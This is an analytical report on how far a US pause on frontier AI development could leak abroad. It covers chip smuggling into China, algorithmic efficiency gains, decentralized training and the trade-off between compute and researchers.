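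On the export side, indictments and press investigations describe about 280,000 H100-equivalents that disappeared from legal supply chains. Half of these are from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up, assuming that authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

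Reporters had counted dealers in China and asked how much they sold. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of dealers by a plausible yearly volume for each, added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and got about 700,000. The combined estimate is the average of the two sets of simulations.

The detection rate is largely a guess, borrowed from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Official records help little. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, far fewer than any of these estimates. But the estimates at each end are close enough that smuggling is unlikely to be negligible. Selling the chips isn't illegal inside China, so a relocated team could buy them fairly openly, though it would have to assemble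 its cluster from many small lots.

### The Nvidia chips in Hong Kong

Since December 2025 the United States has also allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. By May 2026 American officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that at least ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, got permission to buy H200s.

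The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out, because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

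On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them and related products there in its latest quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips. Most of the Hong Kong stockpile must therefore have been sold in other quarters or still belong to Nvidia, unless the sources' figure is too high.

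If the figure is right, Beijing could add 600,000 H100-equivalents to the mainland's supply by approving imports. That is about as much as the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Washington would find it very hard to get those chips back. An American pause might prompt the approval by giving China a chance to take the lead.

### Would a relocated team find chips to spare?

Chinese companies are already short of chips. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, CNA reports. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year from orders that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others have placed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

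The shortage could get worse. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The November rule threatens those leases, and companies that lose them will want more chips at home. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that needs no American licence. If these cards arrive, the companies could use them to serve some users and free some better chips for training.

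The Chinese government could order a company to make room for the newcomers. It probably would not give them their own cluster, because they would be more useful at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

A team that moved to China would also lose the chance to buy the best chips anywhere else, because American export rules would treat it as a Chinese company. The founders would have to give up most American investors and customers, and might never be able to go home safely. In China they would work under state censorship and, in many cases, in a foreign language. Researchers who grew up there would find the move much easier, and could take jobs at existing laboratories.

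### Gaining without anyone moving

Chinese laboratories could also benefit from an American pause without recruiting anyone. The best evidence on how close they are to the frontier comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the strongest are Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two of them were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

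This kind of lag is the time between a leading model reaching some level and a follower matching it. It can understate the leaders' advantage, because followers may tune their models to well-known tests and leaders may have better models they haven't released.

Supporters and opponents of a pause can both use these numbers. Supporters can argue that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, so it could stop for a while and still have the chips to catch up. Opponents can reply that China got within a few months of the United States with less computing power, so the United States would lose its lead in a pause of any length. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* gives opponents some support. It cites DeepSeek as a sign that developers can adapt to a shortage of computing power, and concludes from this and from Cold War experience that export controls slow a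 rival without stopping it.

How long the lead would last depends on how fast the followers kept going. If the American frontier stood still from the first day of the pause, they would draw level after this long:

| Followers' pace during the pause | 4 months behind | 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half as fast | 8 months | 14 months |
| A quarter as fast | 16 months | 28 months |

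The United States would lose its lead only in the top left case with a six-month pause, but in every case except the slowest with a two-year pause.

Followers would surely slow down without a leader to learn from, but perhaps not immediately. A halt on development would stop new models, but existing ones could stay on sale. Chinese developers could keep learning from the best American models until they matched them, and would lose most of this help only when they took the lead. So opponents are probably right that a long pause would give up the American lead, though a small Chinese lead need not become a large one.

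Beyond that point China would have to rely more on its own computing power. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of its total, it had about 2 million at the end of 2025. Huawei's output this year would bring that to nearly 3 million, not counting licensed Nvidia chips or those of other Chinese designers. A single American laboratory may need 3 million for research and development alone to keep advancing at the recent pace. China's chips are divided among many companies, many of the chips are busy serving users, and the domestic ones are hard to train on. Even if the government pooled them, China could probably advance only at a slower pace. Server prices have tripled, which suggests that computing power limits Chinese companies, however well they have adapted.

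A government that fears any AI more powerful than today's, whoever builds it, may still find a slower advance unacceptable. It would need an agreement with China, such as the joint freeze Susan Rice proposed. A government that cares mainly about its position relative to China could more easily accept a temporary loss, since American companies would resume with far more chips.

Any leakage to Chinese laboratories would consist largely of customers and revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so their AI revenue would double if a tenth of the American companies' moved to them. Customers would have little reason to switch while the American models were still the best on sale, but much more reason after a year or two without an American upgrade. The Chinese companies could spend the new revenue on chips if they found suppliers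 willing to sell to them.

The US government could slow the followers sooner by restricting foreign access to existing models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. But that would deprive the halted companies of foreign revenue when they needed it, and send their foreign customers to the Chinese laboratories even earlier.

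## Could better algorithms or scattered chips make a large cluster unnecessary?

The figure of 160,000 H100s in the Grok 4 example is based on 2025 training methods and chips in one place. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and a few companies have trained small models on chips connected only by the internet. If a pause lasted long enough, a relocated team might not need a large cluster.

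### How researchers measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a team can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Despite the name, gains from better training data count too. Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data may explain most of the improvement.

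To estimate efficiency, researchers take a set of models and record each one's release date, training compute and scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. They can then pick a score and see how the least compute needed to reach it fell over time, or they can fit an equation that relates compute, date and capability across all the models.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The study covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

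Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = k log F + b

In this equation, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share methods. They average 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But the three families contain only twelve models, and calculating the yearly factor from each family separately gives 5x, 4x and 20x. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

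The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he drew a line for each of several capability levels through the models that had reached it with the least compute to date. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute required fell 16x a year on the median line and about 60x a year on an average using weights he chose. The slopes range from 2x to 30,000x a year, and some of the lines are based on two or three models. Scher's best guess is 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x.

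### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured how little compute followers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Unlike pioneers, followers can train a small model on the output of a better one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI notes that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capability with about 3% of the compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they thought were distilled, to isolate improvements in the methods themselves.

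The periods also differ, since the 2024 study ended before developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that this change improved efficiency roughly 10x on some benchmarks.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends heavily on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88% halved every three weeks.

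Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the 2025 benchmark study, thinks Scher's figures are too high. In the discussion of Scher's post, he points out that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more when they answer. But he agrees that 3x is too low for catching up. Shah expected that within a year someone would match the score of a DeepSeek model released in September 2025 with about a thirteenth of the compute, and Scher expected a twentieth.

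Other estimates fall in between. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4x a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is 10x, with a range of 2x to 50x. In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* found that published estimates still disagreed by an order of magnitude.

### From 160,000 chips to a few thousand

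Suppose a relocated team wants only to match Grok 4, so its target stays where it is while methods improve. Each year divides the number of chips by the yearly gain. After three years:

- At 3x a year, the team needs 160,000 ÷ 3³ = 160,000 ÷ 27 ≈ 5,900 H100s.
- At 6x, it needs 160,000 ÷ 6³ = 160,000 ÷ 216 ≈ 740.
- At 16x, it needs 160,000 ÷ 16³ = 160,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 40.

| H100s needed for a 90-day run | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year | 60x a year |
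|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 160,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| After one year | 53,000 | 27,000 | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| After two years | 18,000 | 4,400 | 630 | 44 |
| After three years | 5,900 | 740 | 40 | 1 |

At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for the run would cost about $700 million today. After three years, that would fall to $26 million if methods became 3x more efficient each year, or $3 million at 6x a year. A cluster of 740 H100s is just below the size at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence for Chinese use of foreign data centers. A pause law that banned training runs above a fixed size would have to lower its limit as methods improved, a problem that *The Closing Window* (2026) also raises.

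The effect is much smaller over a six-month pause. Even at 16x a year, the requirement would fall only by a factor of four, to 40,000 H100s.

These figures leave out experiments, though a team copying an old model could skip many of them.

### Would methods keep improving during a pause?

Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause than before it, though the table assumes the same rate. Developers need large clusters to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reviews past advances and reports that the most important ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A pause would close the laboratories that run most of these experiments.

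Some improvements also do little for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the paper projected this trend to the larger models of 2023, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the gains it could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes it tested helped only a little, however much compute was used.

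If that pattern holds, the lower rows of the table are too optimistic. A method that saves a lot of compute in a run the size of Grok 4's may save much less in a run a thousandth as large. In the 16x column, the three-year figure implies that someone could reproduce Grok 4 with 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. That isn't impossible, but a line fitted to two years of data is not a good enough reason to plan on it.

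Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow progress in algorithms. Their evidence is thin, because they trained only very small models and extrapolated the results to runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over a recent year with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. A pause in one country would not stop foreign laboratories from improving their data or publishing what they learned.

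So a pause would probably slow these gains without ending them. If methods improved at half their usual pace, three years would bring eighteen months of progress. The Grok 4 run would then need about 31,000 H100s if the usual gain is 3x a year, 11,000 if it is 6x, and 2,500 if it is 16x.

### Matching an old model and passing it

A team that reproduces Grok 4 in 2029 will have a four-year-old model. The evidence conflicts on whether better methods could also let the team surpass the best models of 2026.

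Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, the compute needed for a modest score on one benchmark fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. But compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The training compute of the top model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, which could alone account for the whole improvement in the top score. These results suggest that a team with a small cluster could match old models with relatively little compute but would still struggle to pass the leaders.

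The best model in their data was GPT-4.5, and its successor, GPT-5, fits their conclusion badly. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run, yet on the capability scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 by about as much as the leading models usually gain in a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with a recent total of 0.55. A team with a fixed cluster would then advance at a little over half the recent pace, though the range allows for anything from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

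Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, so it isn't evidence that a small team could do the same. A relocated team could use less compute for the final training run but would still need chips to discover the better methods.

### Spreading a run over several sites

A team that can't find one large cluster might combine several smaller ones, but the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results. Each group of chips processes part of a batch of data, works out how the model's weights should change, and shares those changes with the other groups so that they all continue from the same model. In a normal data center this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

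Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for scattered computers to exchange every change to a large model's weights during training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

Newer methods reduce the data sent between sites. In one, called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before it shares the accumulated changes, so it sends about 500 times less data. Sites can also round the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes. Each of these methods makes the finished model slightly worse, and researchers have not yet tested many of them at large scale or in combination.

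The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that held for a run the size of Grok 4's, a team using eight data centers would need 240,000 H100s instead of 160,000, or 30,000 at each site. Rent for 90 days would rise from $700 million to about $1 billion. A team with rich backers might accept that, because each site would need only about 44 MW for its computers, and far more places can supply 44 MW than the 230 MW a single site would need.

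Large companies have their own reason to develop this kind of training, since few places can supply several gigawatts at once. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Such a run relies on dedicated fibre-optic links between large data centers, and a tenant would have to arrange those links with every landlord.

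Spreading a training run across several sites would help most in Europe, where many sites are small. But it makes the chip shortage worse, because the team needs 50% more chips and must find several companies with chips to rent at the same time.

### Training over the internet

A different approach is to pool thousands of small computers whose owners volunteer them or rent them out. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from large companies linking their own data centers. Pooling has produced much smaller models. At the end of 2025, the largest completed pre-training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total or less. One of those runs produced INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Templar, was training a model with 72 billion. At its speed at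 the time, Templar would have needed almost eighteen years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

Training runs over the internet have grown about 20x a year since 2020, while the largest conventional runs have grown about 5x. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. If a pause stopped the largest conventional runs from growing, internet training growing at 20x a year would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years.

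The growth can only continue if somebody supplies the computers. Epoch AI looked at two large networks to see how many people might contribute:

- **Folding@home**, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. In 100 days that would supply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the Grok 4 run.
- **Bitcoin mining** uses about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money spent on AI would pay for a site of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

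Epoch AI estimates from these cases that internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it doubts they will gather frontier-scale compute this decade. To reach that scale, a network would have to reward its contributors about as well as Bitcoin rewards miners.

Better methods would help these networks too. Epoch AI estimates that a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute to make up for infrequent communication. A network the size of Folding@home at its peak would therefore need a 150-fold gain in efficiency to train a model matching Grok 4 in 100 days. That would take about four and a half years if efficiency improved 3x a year, or a little under three years at 6x.

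A well-funded laboratory would be unlikely to train a model on scattered chips, since a data center does the same work with far less compute. The method matters more for groups that could never rent a large cluster, but they could only use it to build models comparable to those from several years ago.

### Starting from an open-weight model

A relocated team could also skip pre-training by downloading an open-weight model and improving it. The best open-weight models trailed the leading models by about four months in 2026, so the team would start well ahead of one that had to rebuild a year-old model from scratch.

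Starting from an open-weight model can save a lot of compute. Scher believes that for most of the models in his data, developers used less than a tenth as much compute for post-training, the stages after pre-training, as for pre-training. If a tenth were enough in the Grok 4 example, the team would need no more than about 16,000 H100s for 90 days. But Scher names Grok 4 as an exception, because xAI used a lot of reinforcement learning. Teams that want to improve on a strong open-weight model will probably need to use a lot of it too.

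Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training, because the computers that generate attempts at tasks can work from a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines or groups of machines to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model from Alibaba. Generating and checking attempts took about four times as much compute as updating the weights, so most of the work did not need a fast connection. A team could keep a modest central cluster for the updates and rent the rest of the compute wherever it was available.

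A team that started from a downloaded model would still inherit that model's limits. If the original developer made the model too small or left important subjects out of its data, the team could only partly correct that without a new pre-training run. The team's head start would also depend on foreign companies continuing to publish their best weights.

### How long compute would remain a constraint

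A training run is no longer hard to find a site for once it needs only about 5,000 H100s, slightly less computing power than the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented in Indonesia. Repeatedly dividing the starting requirement by each yearly gain shows how many years that would take. The middle column uses the earlier guess of 800,000 H100-equivalents for a leading run in mid-2026, and the last column assumes the pause halves the pace of improvement.

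| Yearly gain | Grok 4 run | Leading run of mid-2026 | Leading run of mid-2026, progress at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.2 years | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 6x | 1.9 years | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 16x | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 60x | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |

The higher rates are for catching up with existing models, as this team would be doing, and the team could also learn from the halted companies' models while they stayed on sale. But those rates come from short and noisy records, and smaller training runs may gain less. A rate between 6x and 16x seems plausible at first, with slower progress later. On those assumptions, lack of compute would keep a small team from matching the best models of 2026 for about two to six years, though starting from open weights could shorten that time.

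Compute would matter for longer to a team that wants to build something better than those models, because its target would rise as it advanced. With as many chips as the leading laboratories have, it could perhaps sustain half the recent pace of progress, but with 5,000 H100s it would probably spend most of a pause catching up.

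## Does the location of chips matter more than the location of researchers?

Leakage depends on whether chips or researchers are scarcer at the destination. If Abu Dhabi had a large cluster and nobody to run it, fifty experienced researchers would make a big difference there, and another shipment of chips would make hardly any. A Beijing laboratory with plenty of good researchers and a long queue for its chips would gain much more from the chips. Chips matter more than researchers only if most destinations are short of chips and researchers can't make up for the shortage by working more cleverly.

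### A worked example

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At 0, the firm needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs cars and drivers. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one caps output however much the firm has of the other. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

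Suppose research output Y depends on compute K and researchers L, each measured as a fraction of its original level, with equal weights. The standard formula, with σ for the elasticity, is:

Y = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

At an elasticity of exactly 1 this becomes Y = √(K × L). If compute falls to a tenth and staff stay the same:

- At 0.5, Y = 1 ÷ (½ × 10 + ½ × 1) = 1 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 18%.
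- At 1, Y = √0.1 ≈ 32%.
- At 2, Y = (½ × √0.1 + ½)² ≈ 43%.

The team could then try to recover by doubling one of its inputs:

| Research output | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the compute, all the staff | 18% | 32% | 43% |
| The same, with twice the staff | 19% | 45% | 75% |
| The same, with twice the compute | 33% | 45% | 52% |

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is 0.5, extra researchers are almost useless, and even an unlimited number would raise output only to 20%. If it is 2, the team gains more from doubling its staff than from doubling its chips, although doubling the staff is a much bigger step because the team has only a tenth of a cluster. So the case for watching chips is strong if the elasticity is below 1 and much weaker if it is well above 1.

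Equal weights probably understate the role of compute. If companies spend their research money sensibly, the weight on compute should equal its share of that money. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is between 59% and 75%, and use 67%. Company accounts, as reported by Epoch AI, fit this range. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, so compute was 75% of the two costs combined. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year, so its compute share was 72%. Both shares would be higher if the staff figures excluded people who do no research.

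If compute has a weight of two-thirds, losing nine-tenths of its chips reduces a team's output more than losing nine-tenths of its staff at all three elasticities. A team that keeps all its staff but only a tenth of its chips produces 14%, 22% or 30% of its old output, while a team that keeps all its chips but only a tenth of its staff produces 25%, 46% or 60%.

### Estimates from AI laboratories

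Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected headcounts, pay, chip rental prices and training compute for 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over that period, so a company that could easily substitute compute for employees should have started using far more compute per employee.

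The first version of the calculation treats all research compute alike and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. When pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, so compute and employees look like good substitutes.

Their second version counts experiments close in size to the leading models. As those models grew, each experiment became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that researchers and large experiments work only in fixed proportions.

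Both results reflect the fact that companies spent a shrinking share of their research money on pay. If they were buying raw compute instead, they were replacing people with something that kept getting cheaper. If they were buying frontier experiments, they were spending more and more on something whose price was rising faster than pay, presumably because extra staff could not replace it.

In the equal-weights example, a team that loses nine-tenths of its chips keeps 46% of its old output if the elasticity is 2.58, and 10% if it is 0. Even on the estimate more favourable to exiles, they would lose over half of their research output.

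The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An error in this ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio were constant, but if it varied, both estimates could be wrong. They warn that the second could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio holds the number of frontier experiments constant. The headcounts also include people who do no research, and many of the pay figures come from job postings and salary websites.

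Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways. For DeepMind alone, where the pay data are best, the two estimates were 2.30 and about 0. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate dropped to 0.89. They describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make even raw compute and researchers weak complements.

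Which of the two versions is closer to the truth depends largely on whether methods that work in small experiments also work in large models. If they do, a team with a few thousand chips can find good methods, and the first version is closer. The second is closer if researchers have to test ideas near full size. Epoch AI calls this question a crux in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the largest gains grew with scale, which favours the second version. But Epoch AI considers the evidence for a bottleneck from large-scale testing shaky.

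Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest how laboratories could settle the matter. A laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also want randomised compute budgets, but they acknowledge that testing methods at frontier scale requires a frontier cluster, which few organisations have.

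In the meantime, economists have assumed a value for the elasticity or borrowed one. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1 before testing other values. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.61, the team in the example would keep 21% of its output.

If the computing power needed for a frontier experiment depends on the size of the leading models, a pause would help researchers who move abroad in one respect. A small laboratory can run fewer such experiments each year as those models grow. If a pause froze the models' size, a fixed cluster could run the same number every year.

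### When AI systems do the research

So far the researchers in the formula have all been people, but a laboratory with spare compute can also add research labour by running AI systems that do research. Tadepalli models research as a large number of tasks, some of which AI can do. As AI's share of the tasks grows, staff count for less in his formula and the compute that runs the AI systems counts for more, so a place with many chips needs fewer skilled immigrants.

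People would still matter for quite a while. At his elasticity of 0.61, if AI could do half of the tasks, a staff with unlimited compute for running AI systems could produce at most about six times as much research as it would without AI. If AI could do nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. The tasks that still need people would therefore limit the laboratory severely at first, and much less as AI becomes able to do more of them.

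*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an extreme case in which human researchers play no part. In its formula, the pace of research depends on how capable the existing models are and how much compute the laboratory gives to research. The paper assumes, without measuring it, that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute would then advance about a third as fast, wherever the world's researchers lived.

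Laboratories still need human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and that Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain with one of its models. They find the size of these self-reported gains hard to interpret. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's capability index, attempted real tasks from the organization's own work. None met its standard for an employee.

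AI systems doing research would need chips for their experiments as well as the chips they run on. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute laboratories spend on running AI for research, so outsiders can't tell how much the two uses compete for chips.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, shows that research can speed up a lot without more compute, even if compute and researchers are complements. If the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress roughly thirtyfold with no extra compute for experiments. By the same formula, a team with a tenth of its old compute could recover its full output with about 80 times as many researchers. Emigration could not supply that many people, and AI researchers would need chips that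 the team doesn't have.

### Places with people and places with chips

Chinese laboratories have many skilled researchers but only about a seventh of the computing power in the United States. If the two countries had equal talent, and the formula weighted talent and computing power equally, Chinese research output would be between a quarter and a half of American output at elasticities from 0.5 to 2. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind the leaders in 2026.

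The most likely explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading. Denain and Wu note that just learning that something is possible helps a follower focus its efforts. China's record is good evidence that talented people can stay close behind a leader with relatively few chips, but much weaker evidence that they could lead. Researchers who moved abroad would have to lead once they caught up with the halted frontier.

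Spending by Chinese AI companies offers slight evidence on how easily engineers can substitute for chips. If they could do so easily, MiniMax and Z.ai should spend relatively more on staff than American companies do, since pay in China is presumably lower. But compute makes up about three-quarters of the two companies' combined spending on R&D compute and staff. Epoch AI's speculative figures for 2025 put Anthropic's R&D compute at $4.1 billion and all its other spending, apart from serving customers, at $2.9 billion. That other spending covers more than staff, so compute's share on the same measure would be at least 59%, and perhaps as high as at the Chinese companies. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, but these figures don't suggest that the Chinese companies have replaced chips with people.

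The Gulf states have money and chips on order, but few frontier researchers. For now they are also short of chips, because those Washington approved for G42 in 2025 are equivalent to only about 88,000 H100s. Once the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE is running, researchers would be scarcer than chips. A few dozen researchers from OpenAI might then help the Institute of Foundation Models more than another shipment of chips would.

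The formula also leaves out time. A host with a working cluster can recruit researchers in weeks, while getting a cluster may take years. So for a pause of one or two years, a government that wants to limit relocation should worry most about places where large clusters already exist or are nearly finished.

Smaller laboratories also see compute as a barrier. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto company Cohere, told NPR that a slowdown agreed among the leading companies would lock in the advantage of those with the most "compute, capital, and distribution". He did not list talent, but he competes with those companies and was arguing against a slowdown, so he has a stake in the question.

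### How quickly talent has attracted compute

Someone who thinks people matter more can reply that the formula counts all researchers equally, although a few are worth far more than the rest. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A few such people might find the methods that save the most compute. If methods improve sixfold in a year, finding the main ideas is worth more than having a cluster several times larger. And if investors know this, they will provide those people with money and chips wherever they go.

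For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers, who were more concerned about talent and data than about access to compute. But the survey predates today's largest clusters, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the heaviest users of compute worried about it most. People who train frontier models belong to that group. In interviews described in *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, AI researchers expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but also thought that much more thinking could get significantly more out of the same chips. Ho and Whitfill argue, however, that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

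Start-ups founded by people who left leading laboratories give a rough measure of how fast talented people can obtain computing power. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, according to The AI Track's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Signs Nvidia Deal*.

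| Start-up | Offices | Large compute contract | Months from launch | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | United States and Israel | April 2025 | 10 | Google |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | March 2026 | 13 | Nvidia |

Safe Superintelligence had about 20 employees in March 2025, according to Computing's *Alphabet and Nvidia back Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence*. A month later, Google's cloud division agreed to sell it access to TPUs, Google's AI chips. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reports that investors had valued the company at $32 billion, or about $1.6 billion per employee. The size of the TPU contract is not public.

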